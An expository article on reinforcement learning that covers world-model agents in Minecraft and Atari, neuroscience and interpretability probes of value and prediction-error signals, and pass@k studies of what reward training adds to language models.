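A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next. Once it predicts well enough, an agent can practise inside it without playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, the best-known agent of this kind. DreamerV3 turns each observation into a compact description, predicts the next descriptions and rewards, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps. It uses a value estimate to account for rewards after the last step.

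DreamerV3's most famous result came in Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, use them to mine materials for better tools, and dig deep. All the DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 36,000 steps per half hour. No earlier system had done this without human data or a planned series of lessons. Even at the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only about 0.4% of episodes.

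The agent received rewards for a sequence of 12 items on the way to the diamond, not just for the diamond itself. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, as earlier work had done, so that the agent didn't have to hold a key down for long.

To test where the learning came from, the researchers stopped either the rewards or the observations from shaping the world model's descriptions on 14 other tasks. Removing the observations' influence hurt learning much more, which is consistent with each reward containing little information.

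Newer world models have improved on DreamerV3's median score of 0.49 in the two-hour Atari test. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reached 0.77, and *Simulus* (2025) reached 0.98. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) made world models predict which parts of the screen would change as well as how the screen would look. This raised the performance of strong existing models by 10–45% on several benchmarks.

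Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, starts from recordings of human play rather than from nothing. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings and never let it practise in the real game. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. When only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' actions, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when all of them did, so it had learned most of how Minecraft works from footage alone.

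### Reaching goals without a reward

A machine can also learn without a score. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, gave simulated robots no reward and no demonstrations. After each attempt, the method treats the places the robot reached as its goals, so the robot learns how to reach them even when it misses its original target. The network learns to tell which later states follow from a given state and action, and the policy picks actions that make the requested state likely.

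Networks in reinforcement learning typically have between two and five layers. Wang's team used up to 1,024, and the added depth improved performance 2 to 50 times, depending on the task. Deeper networks also learned new kinds of behaviour. With four layers, a simulated humanoid threw itself towards its target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. Such depth had rarely helped when networks learned from rewards, possibly because rewards supply too little information to train so many layers. Someone still has to specify a goal, and the method suits goals that a designer can describe as a state to reach, such as being at a particular spot. A goal like winning more often than losing is harder to describe that way.

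### How people compare

The table shows how long one person would have to play without a break to match each system's experience. The board game times are rough because they assume ten minutes for a game of backgammon and an hour for Go or chess.

| System | Experience | Equivalent play without a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, first version | 300,000 games | about 6 years | Matched the best earlier programs |
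| Deep Q-network (2015) | 200 million frames per game | 38 days | Over 75% of the human score in 29 of 49 Atari games |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 4.9 million games | about 560 years | Beat the AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | about 5,000 years | Beat Stockfish |
| OpenAI Five | ten months of self-play | about 45,000 years | Beat the Dota 2 world champions |
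| DreamerV3, Minecraft | 100 million steps | 58 days | Diamonds in about 0.4% of episodes |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 frames per game | 111 minutes | Above the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games |
| Wayfarer | 200 million frames per game | 38 days | Median of 69% of the human score in ten hard Atari games |

A Dota professional with 20,000 hours of practice has played the equivalent of a little over two years without a break. Experienced Minecraft players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. But networks can now learn some simple Atari games from as little play as a person needs. The human scores in the Atari comparisons come from a tester with two hours of practice, and the best human players score far higher.

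The comparison is also unfair to the machines, because an adult who starts a new game already has decades of experience with objects, falls and keys that open doors. Dubey, Agrawal, Pathak and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, enemies and a key, then changed how it looked while keeping the rules and the solution the same. In some versions, they replaced the familiar pictures with plain coloured blocks. In others, they hid which parts of the screen were objects, or gave different appearances to things that behaved alike.

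People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the researchers removed many of the cues together, players took more than 20 minutes. General expectations, such as that the world contains objects and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a key or a ladder looks like. Most of these changes made little difference to a program that learned the game from scratch, because it had none of these expectations to begin with.

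Prior knowledge accounts for at least a tenfold difference in human speed on this game. It probably accounts for more, because people playing the disguised versions still knew that a game has a goal, that the arrow keys move something and that dying is bad. But the experiment can't show that prior knowledge explains the whole gap between people and machines, since nobody can test an adult who has none. People may also learn more from each attempt than machines do.

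A recent Minecraft result shows how prior knowledge can help a machine. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents running Google's general-purpose language model to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, which takes far more steps than finding a diamond. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, compared with a median of 45 hours for human players to finish the game's main story. To find a hidden stronghold, one agent stood in two different places, threw an object that flies towards the stronghold from each, and calculated where the two paths crossed. A network that starts with random weights would have to discover that method, or one equally good, by accident.

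The Gemini agents' results are not directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because the agents read text instead of pixels and wrote programs for a software library that already handled actions such as walking to a point or digging a block. They still needed practice, and took about 21 hours to discover that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing the dragon.

### Cheap repetition, fixed rules and an exact score

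The four Gemini agents died 605 times, and each death set them back a few minutes. Go-Explore could restore any saved moment, and AlphaZero could play 44 million games because a lost game harms nobody. But a physical robot wears out and can hurt someone while it is learning. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using vision. At ten interactions per second, a single real robot would need almost four months without a pause. A task whose result takes a year to arrive, such as a course of medical treatment, allows very few attempts.

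Simulation can get around some of this. Lintunen and Machado point to learned systems that steer balloons through the stratosphere and beat elite table-tennis players, although the designers of such systems, not the learner, worked out how to divide the task into longer actions. Engineers can simulate the physics of balloons and table tennis fairly well, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a negotiation or a hospital ward.

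The rules of chess don't change, so the skill AlphaZero acquired in nine hours does not go out of date. But a system that trades in a market or defends a computer network faces people who change their behaviour in response to it. Self-play prepares a learner for opponents who adapt, but only under fixed rules, and KataGo's defeats suggest that even then it doesn't prepare the learner for every opponent.

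Games are most unusual in how they measure success. A chess player can't get a checkmate by merely appearing to have won. OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 still used added rewards for progress because the final result was too rare to learn from, and this required deciding in advance what counted as progress. A tutor or an office assistant has no such final result, so every available score is somebody's estimate of how well the work went.

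## What probes find inside brains and trained networks

The learned values for the corridor of five squares are stored in a table that anyone can read. A trained network produces thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers, called activations, each time it processes an input. Some of these might encode an estimate of value or the location of a goal, or the network might work without representing either. Researchers use two methods to find out.

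### Reading a quantity and changing it

Probing means recording internal activity on many inputs and fitting a simple formula, the probe, that predicts some quantity from that activity. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activity contains information about that quantity. Intervention means changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour.

A probe can find information that a machine doesn't use, as MENACE shows. The total number of beads in its opening box is 12 + 3 × wins + draws − losses, so the total is a fairly good guide to the machine's record. But the total has no effect on the next move, which counting beads alone could not reveal. Doubling the beads of every colour would leave the odds of each move the same, whereas adding beads of a single colour would change them.

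A probe can also compute the quantity on its own from raw information passing through the network. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes that see only the original input. Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough edit will disrupt almost any system. The most convincing result is a specific change in behaviour that researchers predicted and that random edits of the same size rarely produce.

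### Juice, cues and silence

The best-known probing result comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrains of monkeys. He interpreted the recordings with Peter Dayan and Read Montague in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). At first the cells fired a burst when the monkey received a drop of juice without warning. After the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the cue, the cells nearly stopped firing when the juice was due.

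All of these responses match the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. Suppose the juice is worth 1, future rewards are not discounted, and the cue comes at an unpredictable moment, so the predicted value just before the cue is about 0.

| Event | Reward + value after − value before | Prediction error | Response of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
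| Cue, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to come | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Pause |

The pause is the most informative response. Nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so the cells must receive a prediction that includes the time of the reward. The recordings also count against the idea that these cells simply signal pleasure, because the juice is the same before and after learning.

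More than one version of the learning rule matches the standard recordings. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model made of many small agents, each with its own discount factor and hypothesis about the current state. The model's error signal also matches those recordings.

A prediction error also requires stored values to compare with what happens. *Condition interference in rats performing a choice task* describes cells whose activity followed such values. The cells were in part of the frontal cortex and in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The researchers calculated the values by fitting a learning model to the rats' choices.

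These studies recorded activity without changing it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues changed it in an experiment based on an effect called blocking. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The researchers then played the sound while showing a light, and gave the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error. But when the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine cells as the reward arrived, the rats later responded more to the light alone. The artificial burst of dopamine activity had caused learning, as the theory says a real prediction error would.

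Dopamine probably does more than drive learning. A rival account is that dopamine affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. *Putting desire on a budget* combines both roles in one temporal-difference framework. Steinberg's result is hard to explain by motivation alone, because the rats kept responding to the light when the laser was off.

### Cells that expect different amounts

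In the simplest theory, every dopamine cell signals the same error, measured against one average prediction. Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues challenged this part of the theory in *A Distributional Code for Value in Dopamine-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They analysed recordings from mice that received drops of seven sizes at random. Cells differed in the drop size at which their response switched from a pause to a burst, so a medium drop could make one cell pause, signalling a reward worse than predicted, while another cell burst, signalling a reward better than predicted.

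Unequal learning rates can produce such a range. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and a cell's prediction V rises by α⁺ times each positive error and falls by α⁻ times each negative one. The prediction settles where the two effects balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal rates, V is 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V is 7.5, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, V is 2.5. If the reward were always 5, all three predictions would settle at 5. The spread of predictions across cells therefore reflects how variable the reward is, which is lost in an average. Dabney and colleagues found that cells with higher switching points did amplify positive errors more than negative ones, and they roughly reconstructed the range of drop sizes from the cells' responses.

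*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar diversity in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in decisions. Individual cells also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. Measuring these learning rates tests the mechanism more directly than measuring the cells' predictions at a single moment.

### Does the brain look forwards or backwards?

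The most serious recent challenge came from Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). Temporal-difference learning predicts the rewards that will follow a cue. Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals instead work backwards from a reward to the events that tend to come before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue. A simple temporal-difference model predicts that the dopamine response to each drop will shrink as a mouse comes to expect rewards in that setting, but the measured response grew.

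Lechen Qian, Mark Burrell, Uchida and colleagues replied with a different experiment in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning* (2025). Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then began to receive extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the dopamine response to the odour and the mice's anticipatory licking both fell. When a second odour preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. Temporal-difference models could explain this difference, provided they represented the waiting time between trials suitably, but the backward-looking model could not.

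A theory that lets the modeller choose the states can fit a wide range of results. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training recurrent neural networks with temporal-difference learning. The networks developed similar representations without anyone specifying them. Dopamine signals also differ between parts of the striatum, and *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* attributes this to learned values that fade at different rates. Prediction error still seems the best single account of the fast responses in Schultz's recordings, but exactly what the brain predicts is less settled than textbook diagrams suggest.

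### A goal that researchers could move

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and change any of them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 3.5 million weights that takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses moves. During training, the network received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

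About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. In 11 of the grids, the researchers saw high numbers at the location of the cheese, wherever they put it. To test whether the moves depended on these grids, they replaced their contents with activations from another maze. The most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the grids affect the route mostly by representing where the cheese is, though they evidently also contain a little other information that affects it.

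The researchers then set a single activation in one grid to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This is strong evidence that the network uses the grid to mark where to go.

The edits gave only partial control over where the agent went. Mini and colleagues measured this control by the typical probability of each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one grid edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still reach the square after a wrong move. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

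In another test, researchers recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding an extra copy of it had no effect. The change therefore seems to encode whether cheese is present and where it is, not an adjustable strength of attraction to it.

### Plans inside a box-pushing network

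Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards. The network ran three rounds of internal computation before each move but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, had no built-in search program and no model of the game's rules.

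The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe read only one layer's 32 activations for that square. Probes that read the raw board did far worse. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. The predictions became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board had moved.

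To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations so that squares on the short route read "never" and the start of the long route read as the next step. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of about the same size in random directions.

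| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between repeats, so the raw success rates alone would overstate the finding. The gap over random edits is still large in every row.

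Mohammad Taufeeque, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found weights that extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. This resembles how a low value spreads backwards from a pit, but it happens within a few rounds of computation and doesn't change any weights.

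Both Sokoban networks have a built-in advantage, since their activations form a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found some further evidence in the chess network of Leela Chess Zero, which has the same basic design as a language model. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and interventions showed that the network's choice of next move depended on this information.

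### Chess concepts that grandmasters didn't know

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so its network would share human chess concepts only if they helped it win. Thomas McGrath, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues probed the network for these concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They could predict many of them from its activations, including the balance of pieces and the safety of the king. Many became predictable during a fairly short period early in training. The results show that the information was available in the network, but they don't show how the network used it.

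In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people don't already have. They searched for directions in its activations that separate the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones and an earlier, weaker version of the network improved after training on positions that illustrated it.

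The researchers then gave the remaining positions as puzzles to four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. This suggests that people, or at least the world's best players, can understand what AlphaZero learned from wins and losses. But with only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much came from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

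### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for values and prediction errors in models that write answers to problems. Most of their experiments used versions of Qwen 2.5 already trained with rewards on mathematics. For each token, every layer of such a model produces a list of numbers, 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The paper calls each position in the list a neuron.

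The probe was a small network that read the list at one layer and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Xu and colleagues trained it by temporal-difference learning, treating each token as a step and giving a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the answer. They tested it just before the model began to write, then removed the neurons it weighted least. The probe's performance hardly changed even when only 1% of the neurons were left, and they named those that remained the value neurons. They found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and Gemma models.

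The predictions are informative but not very accurate. The researchers scored them by the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher value than one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. In a Llama model, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.692 on another, compared with 0.661 for question length alone and 0.640 for the model's own stated confidence. By the end of an answer, the scores in several models were mostly above 0.8. The pruning test shows that 1% of the neurons are enough for the prediction, but the other 99% may contain the same information.

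The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Xu and colleagues set the value neurons in one layer, about 36 numbers per token, to zero, and this had large effects.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
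| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

A few positions in a language model often have unusually large or influential activations, so random neurons are a weak comparison. The researchers therefore removed four kinds of components that earlier studies had identified as special. In layer 2, removing three of these changed accuracy by 2 points or less, and removing the fourth lowered it by 9.4 points. Removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2 points.

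The model clearly depends on these neurons, but this doesn't show that it depends on them as estimates of value. A neuron can contribute to many computations, and it would be odd if losing only a forecast of success left a model almost unable to do mathematics. Unlike the Sokoban edits, which made the agent do something specific, these edits mainly broke the model. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and say that large activations could still confound them. A better test would be to raise the estimate during a failing answer and see whether the model stops checking its work. The researchers name this kind of steering as a next step.

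### Neurons that track surprise

Xu and colleagues looked for an equivalent of dopamine cells by selecting answers for which the value estimate had been badly wrong. In each layer, they picked 50 neurons whose activity was high when an answer that seemed likely to fail turned out well, and low when one that seemed likely to succeed turned out badly. Their main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter model. In one solution that began with a low estimate, the neuron's activity jumped around the 300th token, when the model reached a key step, and again near the final answer. In another that began with a high estimate, its activity dropped between the 400th and 600th tokens, when the model made a mistake.

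When the researchers set the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero, the peaks and troughs in neuron 1517's activity moved, while zeroing a random 20% made little difference. This suggests that the two kinds of neurons are connected, but zeroing so much of what the model relies on could also have disturbed neuron 1517's activity in other ways.

Selected examples can make a pattern look stronger than it is. In a later version of the paper, the rank correlation with prediction errors averaged 0.28 across layers at the best setting, where 1 would be a perfect match. A modest signal can still be useful. A probe for prediction errors, trained on one set of problems, guided a search through possible solution steps on another set and raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.4%.

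### What was there before the rewards

Value neurons were largely the same for two different sets of problems, which suggests that they are not a by-product of either set. Of the neurons in the top 1% for either school mathematics or a set of science questions, more than 60% were in the top 1% for both. Because the two lists are the same size, they share at least three-quarters of their neurons. Two random lists would share about 1%.

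The positions of value neurons also carry over between models that developed from the same base model, meaning the model before reward training. Two versions of Qwen 2.5 with different reward training shared about 38% of their value neurons, and each shared about 45% with the base model. (Positions can't be meaningfully compared between, say, Qwen and Llama, because separate pre-training gives the positions unrelated meanings.) Much of the value signal therefore seems to exist before the model receives any reward.

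*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Llama 3 70B. Given simple reward-learning tasks in its input, the model improved at them as the text went on, without any change to its weights. Some of its internal features closely matched temporal-difference errors, and editing those features disrupted the computation of values. Training to predict text was apparently enough to produce these features, perhaps because so much writing describes people who try things and learn from the results.

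*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models in a maze of symbols chosen to have no good or bad associations. They extracted one direction in the models' activations for rewarded paths and another, nearly opposite, for punished paths. Adding the punishment direction while a model worked on unrelated tasks made it express more doubt, refuse more often, backtrack excessively and describe its own state in negative terms. The same directions had these effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, so the rewards seem to have linked its symbols to a distinction the models already had. The researchers interpret the axis formed by the two directions as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

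## Experiments on what reward training adds to a language model

Xu and colleagues found that much of a language model's value signal exists before the model receives any reward. The abilities that reward training seems to teach may also be there beforehand. Reward training could create abilities that the base model lacks, or it could only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only makes existing abilities reliable, its gains are limited, because it will eventually run out of abilities to improve.

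### A model trained without worked examples

The dispute developed around two models that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of them, R1-Zero, went from pre-training to reward training without supervised training on worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover both models, R1-Zero received rewards for a correct answer or working code, and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

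R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. The model learned from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It trained on verifiable rewards, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept the best ones, mixed them with examples of other kinds of writing, and used the roughly 800,000 results for supervised training.
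4. It trained on rewards again, this time with reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

*DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500 on a single attempt. Those scores reflect all four stages of R1's training, so R1-Zero is the clearer test of what rewards can do. But even R1-Zero had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including solutions written by people, so it may have been able to write such solutions, at least occasionally, before reward training began.

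### Counting rare successes

A test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish an ability that a model lacks from one that it shows once in a hundred attempts. Researchers therefore allow many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 256, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. A model that would almost certainly fail the problem in a single attempt will probably solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

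| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Pass@k at a high k therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

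A model's failure in 256 attempts doesn't prove that it can't solve a problem. A model with a 1.2% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem able to solve a problem that it can't. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

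### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare open models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

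They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

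The first 150 steps helped about equally on the training problems and the new ones, and reduced coverage only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

Problem-by-problem comparisons also showed that the base model could solve nearly every problem the reward-trained model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

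Guessing doesn't seem to explain these results. A program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the pattern in programming matched the one in mathematics. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the 25 school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In a smaller check of hard AIME problems, they found valid reasoning for five of six.

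Another comparison used distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k tested. Learning new ways to solve problems can therefore raise scores at every k, which makes it harder to attribute the reward-trained models' results to the measure.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding for a smaller model. Reward training corrected the model's answers to 29 school mathematics problems, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

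### Gains hidden by larger losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found both gains and losses in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but the trained model failed a larger number that the base model had been able to solve.

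This happens because the model learns from problems it already solves in some attempts. If it solves a problem in one of eight attempts, p is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is about 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More practice on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also makes the model favour its most common solutions over rarer ones that other problems may need. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

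Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems that it had just failed in all eight attempts. GRPO can't learn from these attempts because it subtracts the group's average reward from each one, which leaves zero. Their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the average. This makes the usual mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for answers the model rarely tries. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

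A refined version weights each problem by how much practice could still raise pass@k. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with k = 256, the base model solved 16 (53.3%), the model trained with GRPO solved 14 (46.7%), and the model trained with the new method solved 19 (63.3%). On three larger tests, the new method's pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the base model's. The experiment is good evidence that training can avoid the usual loss of coverage, but much weaker evidence that it adds new abilities.

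### Long solutions from short steps

A model can also learn to solve long problems by getting better at short ones. As with the combination lock, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four invented systems of rules that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' pre-training data. One describes movements along a line, with distances written in base 7 using the letters a to g as digits. For example, "ad" forward is +3 and "ef" back is −33, so together they make −30, or "ec" back. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters for 100 steps, using only problems with a single operation.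 They then tested the models on 800 problems that needed two to five operations.

Training raised the success rate to at least one in eight on 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The average success rate on those improved problems was about 60%. A model's success rate on a long problem correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Qu's small models had failed to learn combinations because no complete solution ever appeared, but here each step could earn its own reward.

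Whether the models gained a new ability depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. In their five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. By the measure that Yue and colleagues used on their hardest problems, much of the gain would count as an existing ability that became reliable. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

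### Help at the edge of what a model can do

Another way to reach problems that a model always fails is to show it a few solutions first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea to build a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. They gave a student model up to 256 attempts at each problem to find the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near that edge, and the student learned to imitate them. Next, they trained the student with GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but not all hopeless. They repeated the cycle three times.

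Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that the base models had solved.

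These gains didn't come from rewards alone. The researchers compared the full curriculum with ordinary reward training and the base model, so the results don't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the rewards that followed.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the base models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt. Much smaller reasoning models usually do far better when the output limit is long enough for them to finish. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer or to present it in a format the checker accepts.

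### Finishing, reliability and reach

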